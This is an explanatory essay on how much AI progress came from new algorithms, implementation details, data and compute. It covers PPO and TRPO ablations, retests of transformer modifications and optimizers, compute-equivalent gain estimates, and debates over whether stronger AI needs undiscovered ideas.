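A policy gradient method improves its current policy using experience collected with that policy. This experience is reliable only for judging policies that behave similarly, so a large update can make the agent much worse. Both algorithms therefore try to keep each new policy within a "trust region" around the old one.

Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Let A be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent expected. TRPO, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, solves this problem at each step:

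maximise E[ρ · A], while keeping KL(new, old) ≤ δ

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a policy that chose equally between two actions changes to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is about 0.02. A change to 90% and 10% gives about 0.37. With a limit δ of 0.07, TRPO would allow the first change but not the second. In principle the limit applies in every state, but in practice TRPO uses an approximate average over the states the agent has visited. Even so, each update takes a lot of computation.

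Schulman and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO drops the constraint and maximises

E[min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)]

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. Take ε = 0.2 and a good action with A = 1. Once ρ passes 1.2, the objective stays at 1.2 however probable the action becomes, so its gradient is zero and nothing pushes the probability any higher. If the policy has mistakenly made the action rarer, with ρ = 0.7, the minimum is 0.7 and the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

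Clipping removes the incentive to move further, but it does not stop the policy from moving. Each round of updates starts with the new policy equal to the old one, so ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. A large step can carry ρ far beyond 1.2. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the largest ratios kept exceeding the limit in its experiments.

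They also noticed that the standard PPO program contained nine changes that its paper barely described or left out. Because of limited computing power, they ran the full ablation on only four:

- Value clipping limits how far each value estimate can move in one update.
- Reward scaling divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted total.
- A special initialization starts from orthogonal weight matrices, with a different scale in each layer.
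- Learning-rate annealing lowers the learning rate during training.

The other five limited the range of rewards, normalized observations, limited the range of observations, used a particular smooth activation function, and capped the gradient's overall size.

Engstrom and colleagues tested four implementation changes to PPO by training agents on two simulated robots with all 16 combinations of the changes on or off. They used five seeds for each combination and chose its best learning rate. PPO reached its highest rewards only with reward scaling, learning-rate annealing and a special network initialization.

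They then separated these details from the choice between clipping and TRPO's constraint. The table gives average rewards, each based on at least 80 trained agents.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with the details | PPO without the details | Standard PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | 2791 | 3050 | 2735 | 3292 |
| Hopper | 2043 | 2466 | 2142 | 2513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1030 | 674 | 806 |

On Hopper, standard PPO scores 470 points higher than plain TRPO. Switching to clipping accounts for 99 of those points if it comes before the implementation details, but only 47 if it comes after them. Averaged over the two orders, the implementation details account for 84% of PPO's advantage on Hopper, 81% on Walker2d and 131% on Humanoid. The Humanoid share exceeds 100% because clipping itself lowered the reward.

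These percentages are less exact than they look, because the researchers searched for the best set of implementation details for TRPO but used a fixed set for standard PPO, which somewhat favours TRPO. They also concluded that PPO did about as well without clipping. The results on Hopper and Humanoid fit that conclusion, but on Walker2d removing clipping cut the reward from 3,292 to 2,867, a drop larger than the uncertainty in the two figures. PPO's update is also simpler than TRPO's and takes less computation.

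### Older baselines with proper tuning

By 2017, several new recurrent networks had reportedly beaten the LSTM at predicting text. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retested two of them, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by an automated search over thousands of candidates. The LSTM and the two newer networks had equal parameter budgets, and an automatic tuner chose the learning rate and other settings for each. The tuner tried about 1,500 combinations of settings for one LSTM.

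The table shows perplexities, where lower is better, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters. The published LSTM result is from 2016.

| Network | Published, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Wikitext-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first on Penn Treebank. Melis and colleagues retrained the best models with different seeds and estimated that a gap of 1.0 is reliable, so the LSTM's lead is real, though narrow in one case. The three networks were nearly level on a third collection of text. The researchers thought the highway network gained less from tuning because its inventors had already tuned it heavily.

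The 1997 LSTM won with help from variational dropout, a 2016 technique that switches off random parts of the network during training and keeps the same parts off for a whole passage. Without it, the larger LSTM's perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5, a bigger difference than any between the three designs on Penn Treebank. Researchers had made progress since 1997, but it came from this technique rather than from the newer designs.

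In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found similar problems in metric learning, which trains a network to give similar lists of numbers to pictures of the same thing and different lists to pictures of different things. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but many compared a new training loss on a newer, stronger network with an old loss on a weaker one. Many also chose when to stop training by accuracy on the test set. The researchers gave every loss the same network and lists of the same length, and tuned its settings with 50 rounds of automatic search, using cross-validation on the training classes to choose the best. On three collections of images, the newer losses did about as well as the contrastive loss of 2006, and the researchers judged the improvement over time marginal at best.

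Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google ran the best-known retest of transformer modifications, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They put more than 40 published modifications into one codebase and tested them with the same training recipe on a model of about 220 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were either minor changes or had been developed in that codebase. This suggests that some modifications depend on unreported details of the surrounding code, as PPO did.

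### Retests since 2025

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They trained 19 variants and an unmodified transformer, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 billion tokens, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Six variants were better than the unmodified model by more than twice the variation between seeds, six were worse by more than that, and seven were within that range. Some of the 19 comparisons will look significant by chance, and after a correction for this, only two improvements remained. One of those two variants failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three seeds.

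Only Softpick, which replaces attention's softmax with a version that gives exactly zero weight to low-scoring words, remained significant after the correction. It raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. This result is shaky because the correction treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. A test that allows for that uncertainty gave p = 0.0053. Multiplying this by 19, the number of comparisons, gives about 0.10, which would not normally count as significant.

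The failures are also open to doubt, since Zhao and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each variant. Attention residuals lost 6 points in their test, although Moonshot had reported consistent gains from the method and another developer has adopted it. Either the gains don't carry over to other models, or the shared settings suited this variant badly. How bad a variant looks also depends on the measure. Replacing the softmax with a logistic function raised the model's loss by only 2.4% but cut its average benchmark score by 16 points.

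Optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, have been retested more thoroughly. The standard one for language models is AdamW, which gives each weight its own step size based on that weight's recent gradients. Researchers have claimed that newer optimizers reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

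They tuned in three phases. For small models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. For medium models, they retuned only the settings whose best value changed with scale. For the largest models, they predicted the settings from a fitted formula. To measure a speedup, they calculated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the new optimizer's loss, and divided by the number the new optimizer had used.

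Correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a small model, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup was only about 1.1 times, with no improvement on benchmarks. A fair comparison requires tuning each optimizer separately, because their best settings differ. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

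The fastest optimizers, including Muon, Soap and Kron, which adjust the gradients of a whole weight matrix together, were still about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models below 520 million parameters. Wen and colleagues disagree with another careful comparison from 2025, in which two optimizers that do not use matrices beat Muon. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, because the other group's most heavily tuned experiments processed far fewer tokens per update. If so, a fair ranking at one batch size may not hold at another.

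Claims about reasoning models face a simpler problem: the tests are very short. The 2024 AIME competition has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would give its scores a standard deviation of 8.4 points, though the real figure is smaller because problems differ in difficulty. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, which affected only how the finished model picked its words. Running the same model on different computers changed the score by up to 8 points.

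A retest of published models under the same conditions averaged ten runs on each AIME test. One small model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored 28.7% on the 2024 problems. Three versions of it with further reinforcement learning scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, though their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. A fourth version, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%, and on the 2025 problems it scored 30.3% against the original model's 22.3%. Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a model that had not learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and supervised training on worked solutions gave consistent gains.

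Hochlehnert and colleagues cast doubt on small improvements to reinforcement learning, but not on reinforcement learning itself, because R1-Zero's gain on AIME was far too large to come from differences in random seeds or hardware.

### Does this make ideas unimportant?

These retests show that a published gain of a few per cent is poor evidence for the idea it is credited to. The wider conclusion that new ideas contribute little and that progress comes from tuning and scale has several problems.

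Most of the new methods that were retested were variations on an established design. The failure of a new recurrent cell or attention formula may not be evidence against recurrence or attention itself. None of these groups found that the networks of 1990 equalled the transformer, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the transformer performed better than LSTM networks.

The baselines also included earlier successes. The unmodified transformer in the 2026 test already had gated activation functions from 2020, which Narang and colleagues had found helpful, and a newer way of marking word positions. Each retest therefore measures what the latest proposals add to a system that already includes the best of the older ones. A low success rate can still produce steady progress. If one proposal in 20 makes training 10% more efficient, 200 proposals give ten such gains, which together make training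 about 2.6 times as efficient.

Some implementation details may also help carry out the idea itself. PPO's clipping was supposed to keep successive policies close together, but it did not enforce its limit. Well-tuned PPO agents still stayed within a trust region as TRPO measures it, and Engstrom and colleagues found that the minor implementation changes affected how far the policies moved. The idea of a trust region may therefore be sound even though clipping contributed little, and changes that nobody had connected with the idea may have helped carry it out.

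This argument can easily go too far, because anyone can call a useful trick an idea that nobody understands yet, and no experiment could prove them wrong. The claim becomes testable if the supposed idea predicts which substitutes will work. Santurkar and colleagues ran a successful test of this kind with variants of batch normalization. The optimizer results also suggest a common idea, since several quite different rules gave similar speedups and all treat the gradient as a matrix.

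Reward scaling is another candidate. PPO divides rewards by their typical spread, and DreamerV3 compresses them with a logarithm. Both stop the size of an update from depending on a game's scoring units. If that is why they work, each should partly substitute for the other, so adding one should help most where the other is missing. In Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, DreamerV3's techniques helped PPO on Atari with raw scores but not in general, which fits this prediction.

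## How much progress came from algorithms, data and compute

Over the past decade, methods and data improved and computing power grew enormously, so comparing a model from 2014 with one from 2023 shows only the combined effect. A fair test of one optimizer or attention formula doesn't measure the total gain from all such changes either. To separate the effects of methods, data and computing power, researchers express each improvement as the amount of training compute it saves.

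### Compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a transformer, this is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that methods from 2019 could match the 2012 ImageNet winner with 44 times less compute.

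Gains from successive changes multiply, so researchers divide the total among its causes using logarithms, which add. Suppose one change brings a 100-fold gain and a later one a 10-fold gain. The total gain is 1,000-fold, and the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The earlier change contributes 2 of the 3, or 67%.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain for language models from published results. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia text or Penn Treebank, and fitted a version of the scaling formula in which parameters and data count for more as the years pass:

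L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a fixed starting date, and g and h are the rates at which methods improve. If better methods make each parameter as useful as two were before, and each token as useful as four, the model performs as if it had eight times its actual compute.

The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, the compute needed therefore fell about 22,000-fold, while the compute used grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth and better methods for 42%. Later papers often give the 22,000 figure for 2012–2023, the span of the dataset.

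Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, since no models in their dataset showed even a 10,000-fold saving. The figure also includes any improvement not explained by the number of parameters or amount of data, so better training text would count as a better algorithm. They estimated the transformer's share separately as a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 46.

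A deeper problem is that the formula treats all models from the same year as equally well made. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that the quality of methods differs between laboratories, and that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods use less data, the fit underestimates the value of data and attributes the difference to the passing of time. The exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, was about 0.04 in Ho's fit but is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so it could be nine times too high.

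Whitfill offers this only as a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models they studied. If the whole growth rate were nine times too high, the 22,000 would shrink to its ninth root, about 3. That is implausibly low, because Hernandez and Brown found that a transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less compute. The bias could also make the estimated growth rate too low. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% when better methods were paired with smaller datasets, and as 16.5% when they were paired with larger ones.

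### Adding up the parts

One way to avoid these statistical problems is to train models with and without particular innovations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They changed one part at a time, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

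| Change | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position signals instead of the 2017 kind | 1.44 |
| Gated activation function instead of an ungated one | 1.17 |
| Simpler normalization formula | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

They then changed several parts together. Going by the separate tests, reverting the activation function, normalization, position signals and learning-rate schedule to an early transformer recipe should have reduced the gain by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. The modern transformer's gain over an LSTM was also smaller than predicted. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

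Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the rest of it was built for a different engine. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed, though the size of the effect depends on the method. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9, so the four later changes may have overlapped less than the main figures suggest.

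Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took their gains from earlier papers. These were about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks), up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even with all of these, the total gain at small scale was about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain out of the 22,000.

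### A gain that grows with compute

The missing factor could come from innovations that help more as models get larger. To look for these, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTM networks with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 and fitted the remainder to a power of the compute C:

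- modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)
- early transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 · C^(−0.089)
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. When the transformer's compute rises tenfold, the LSTM's must rise about 24-fold, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the gain from the later refinements hardly changes with scale.

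Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how laboratories divided compute between parameters and data. Kaplan's 2020 rule favoured larger models, while the 2022 Chinchilla results favoured more data. Assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much more compute the older rule would require. For 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of a 2023 training budget, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A model trained according to the Chinchilla formula can match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

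Extending all these results to the 2023 budget gives a total gain of 3,360:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to early transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. Ho's total is 6.5 times as large, and the difference could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the exponents.

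This result supports both sides of the dispute in part. The transformer, a design from 2017, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gain, which suggests that a single good idea can matter more than years of refinement. But its advantage was modest when little compute was used, so much of its value came from compute. The comparison also doesn't show how far the ideas of 1990 would have gone, because it starts from the LSTM, which was invented later.

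### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest models in these experiments took roughly 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 figures come from extending the fitted lines to about 100,000 times as much compute. Over that range, small errors in the exponents have a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

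The LSTM's exponent is also less certain than the transformer's, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues took many of their LSTM settings from a 2017 paper by Melis and colleagues, which showed how much tuning could improve an LSTM. One of those settings passed errors back through at most 32 tokens. Better settings at larger sizes might narrow the gap. Longer passages might widen it, because all the models read only 128 tokens at a time and transformers tend to gain more from long passages.

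### Why the same models show 63% progress or none

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that settles on one design, a transformer with a mixture of experts, and trains it with more compute every year. The design's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute. If training budgets grow at the recent rate of about 4.1-fold a year, the compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, or more than elevenfold in five years, even though the laboratory never changes its method. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

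In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that gains that grow with scale explain most of Ho's result. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold as models get larger, a method like Ho's counts the growth as new algorithmic progress, although nobody has found a better algorithm. One commenter doubted that Ho's method makes this error. After 2018 the dataset contains many models of different sizes and dates, and if later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. But later models also tended to use more compute, so the effects of compute and date are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues had also tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted the performance of held-out models about as well as their main formula, so their data can't be used to tell whether the gains depended on scale.

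Comparing models over short periods reduces the problem. Davidson (2026) says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. The compute of the best models changes much less in that time than in a decade, so growing returns from old innovations would inflate measured progress only slightly. This argument rests on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would test it.

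### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He compares Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's larger dataset, which contains huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and is probably better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

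He suggested checking this by training an old and a new model recipe on both old and new data. In September 2026, two researchers published a larger version of the experiment. They took one public recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and included changes to the optimizer, position signals, normalization and initial weights. The oldest text collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest was much larger and was chosen with the help of a classifier that predicted which pages would improve a model.

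The researchers compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12.0-fold compute gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying the two would give about 44-fold, but using the newest data and recipe together gave only about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year for six years). As in Gundlach's tests, multiplying the separate gains overstated the combined one. Effects on benchmark scores can add up even when compute gains don't multiply, and the researchers found little interaction between data and recipes in the scores, where adding one effect for each explained 88% of the variation.

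This is compatible with Gundlach's result because the 2019 starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest item in Gundlach's table. Gundlach also found little gain from later refinements. The four that the team tested together gave a combined gain of 1.33. The performance measures also differ, and better data can raise a model's score on school-style questions far more than it lowers its loss on ordinary text.

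The choice of benchmark probably matters a lot. The Pile, a collection that added scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older Reddit-based collection. The researchers suggest that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile might do better on a programming test. The researchers also warn that small models may benefit more from careful selection because they can absorb less, while large ones can make use of poorer text. Several of the newer recipe changes mainly keep large training runs stable, and an experiment this small could hardly show that benefit.

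### Byrnes, Amodei and the missing multipliers

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five kinds:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm. His figure of less than 10 since 2018, which leaves out the transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule, includes 2 or 3 from mixture of experts, less than 1.5 from the refinements that Gundlach tested, and perhaps 2 from later ones.
- Methods that let a model use longer texts. He considers these very important but has no figure for them.
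- Optimizations for particular hardware. They can save a lot of time and money, but they have a ceiling, since a chip cannot do more than 100% of its possible work.
- Better data, including expert-written examples and distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.
- Changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as human feedback, RLVR and the ability to handle images.

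Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small language-model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizations and 8 from data. On a logarithmic scale, learning algorithms would then account for a quarter of the saving and data for about a third. But he chose the four factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

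Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. His team had estimated in 2020 that algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.68 a year, and he guessed that this had since risen to about 4 a year. He treated reinforcement learning for reasoning separately, as a change in what companies were scaling up.

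A four-fold gain each year for seven years would total about 16,000-fold. Commenters objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that at 1.68 a year the total would be only about 38. Byrnes replied that even three of the very large multipliers would give 1,000, and that Amodei must believe in a total of at least 3,000. He suspects that some of this is double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, then buy more chips and see utilization fall to 40% because communication between them becomes a bottleneck. If engineers restore utilization to 60%, their work looks like a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who counts the new chips at 60% utilization has already included it. Amodei's wording supports part of this suspicion, since just before giving the higher figure he noted that the 1.68 left out hardware and efficiency.

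One commenter's data on chip utilization also fit Byrnes's argument. The large training runs the commenter listed used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity from 2019 to 2025, with no steady rise. Engineers had to keep working to stop utilization from falling as clusters grew. Byrnes revised his essay after such comments and raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5 to about 10.

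The same commenter also objected that the original estimate relied on Gundlach's tests of only six innovations, when the field had produced more than 40. A co-author of the paper answered that it covered only the years up to 2023, which put many of the examples outside its scope. Some of the claimed gains may also be too high. The commenter credited the Muon optimizer with a factor of about 2, but its advantage was much smaller in Wen and colleagues' carefully tuned comparison.

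Another example shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data and algorithms in finished models. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. A commenter took this as evidence of algorithms that DeepMind had not explicitly described. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books.

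Anson Ho, first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, replied to much of this in an Epoch AI newsletter. He accepted that better data and scale-dependent innovations had produced many of the gains people had credited to a stream of new algorithms, and he called Whitfill's argument a potentially "devastating rebuttal". But he was wary of relying on one paper that extrapolated so far. He also noted that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

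Ho's guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He admits that this looks odd, because it implies an almost million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' algorithms don't differ enough to explain that. Distillation may account for some of the discrepancy. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, a gain of about 33-fold, but there is no saving if one also counts the compute that trained the teacher.

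### What efficiency cannot measure

Compute-equivalent gain can be measured only if the old method can match the new one's performance. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain may be undefined if the old method levels off too early. In the symmetry task of 1986, for example, no finite number describes what backpropagation added, because the task requires hidden units. When a method makes a new task possible, it is more useful to ask what machines can now do that they couldn't do before.

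Counting operations also misses changes that make more compute usable. The 352-fold gain counts the extra operations an LSTM would need, but not the extra time it would take because, unlike a transformer, it has to read its training text in order. FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention on graphics processors, made some training runs about three times as fast, but it needs no fewer operations, so its gain by this measure is 1. The researchers who compared data and recipes in 2026 concluded that recent work on models was probably valuable mainly because it kept ever larger training runs from breaking down. Part of the million-fold growth in compute therefore depended on better methods, even though Ho's accounting puts all of it under compute.

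Correcting a mistake can also produce a large gain. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to small test models, parameters left out of the count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The correction required no new idea about how a machine can learn, yet its estimated gain of 3.7 is larger than the 1.33 from four architectural and training refinements together. That gain applies only to laboratories that had followed Kaplan's advice, and for many models outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

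## Whether stronger AI needs ideas not yet known

The sources of past gains are weak evidence about whether current methods will hit a barrier. Future progress may not need new concepts even if past progress did. AlphaGo Zero's loop of search and self-play was a new idea, but AlphaZero then mastered chess and shogi with nearly the same loop. Future progress may also need new concepts even if past progress came from making known ones work. Translation software that counted phrases improved for years as its developers added text, but more text would not have enabled it to answer questions.

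### An undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that stronger AI will need new ideas. He sets a high standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which should be able, for example, to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He doesn't expect language models ever to do this, but he thinks a different learning algorithm could, because human brains do.

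The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same six-layered structure. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random connections. The brain's design also has to fit into the small genome, and it changed little after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists. He thinks nobody has found it yet, because neuroscientists' dozens of theories of the cortex conflict and their simulations are still toy models.

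The brain proves that a physical system can learn this way, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is unlike anything known. The code that defines and trains a transformer can also be short, so a compact description does not set the brain apart. A toy simulation does not show that a theory is wrong, either. In 1986 backpropagation could learn two family trees, and nobody could have predicted from that what it would do on modern hardware.

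Byrnes also guesses that the new algorithm could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He thinks superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research once the algorithm was clearly relevant to AGI. He compares this progress to that of AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. But AlphaZero had exact rules and a clear result after every game, and a program learning to run companies would have neither. Diffusion models took five years to get from the first version to one that competed with GANs. But Byrnes starts counting only when the new approach can do intellectual work that language models can't, which makes his figure more plausible but leaves out most of the wait for superintelligence. He guesses that the whole path to AGI will take 5 to 25 years.

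Other critics of language models disagree about what is missing. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, because imitating people cannot take them far beyond what people know. One obstacle, which Sutton's group described in 2024, is that deep networks gradually lost their ability to learn when trained on a long series of changing tasks. The group restored that ability by continually resetting a few little-used units to random weights. Yann LeCun wants machines to predict the consequences of actions as abstract features instead of pixels or words. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, because models generalize much worse than people.

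Some of these proposals draw on old ideas. TD learning was already a way to learn from experience, and the predictron planned with an abstract model in 2016. Sutton and LeCun may be right about what language models lack, even if the remedy is to make known ideas work in a much larger world.

### The gap in sample efficiency

Much of the case that stronger AI needs a new idea rests on sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to become competent. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made this case in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens takes in 200,000 times as much as a person. He thinks recent models improved mostly because companies added more and better data, including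 examples from hundreds of paid experts for each skill.

Samuel Knoche disputes the comparison in a 2026 post. He points out that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how the world works. Such knowledge helped people greatly in a 2018 study by Rachit Dubey and colleagues. They finished a simple platform game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised its objects. Knoche also estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes of data by the age of 12, compared with 80 terabytes for a large set of training text.

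Patel replies that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent, so this much sensory data can't be essential. Evolution couldn't have supplied the equivalent of a trained model either, because the genome is far too small to hold one. Prior knowledge also doesn't explain why a model already trained on trillions of tokens needs so many examples of each new skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

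Knoche answers that a large model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt. But this in-context learning doesn't always match how people learn. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which players see numbers that fit a hidden rule and judge which other numbers fit it. People's judgements were close to those of an ideal statistical reasoner even after one example, while GPT needed several.

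There is also evidence that children get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed the vocabularies of 1,841 children. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to

t^κ

where t is the child's age. If κ is 1, each hour of speech counts equally, and a 10% increase in age raises the odds by 10%. Frank's estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3, so the same increase roughly triples the odds. He then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Their κ was about 1.

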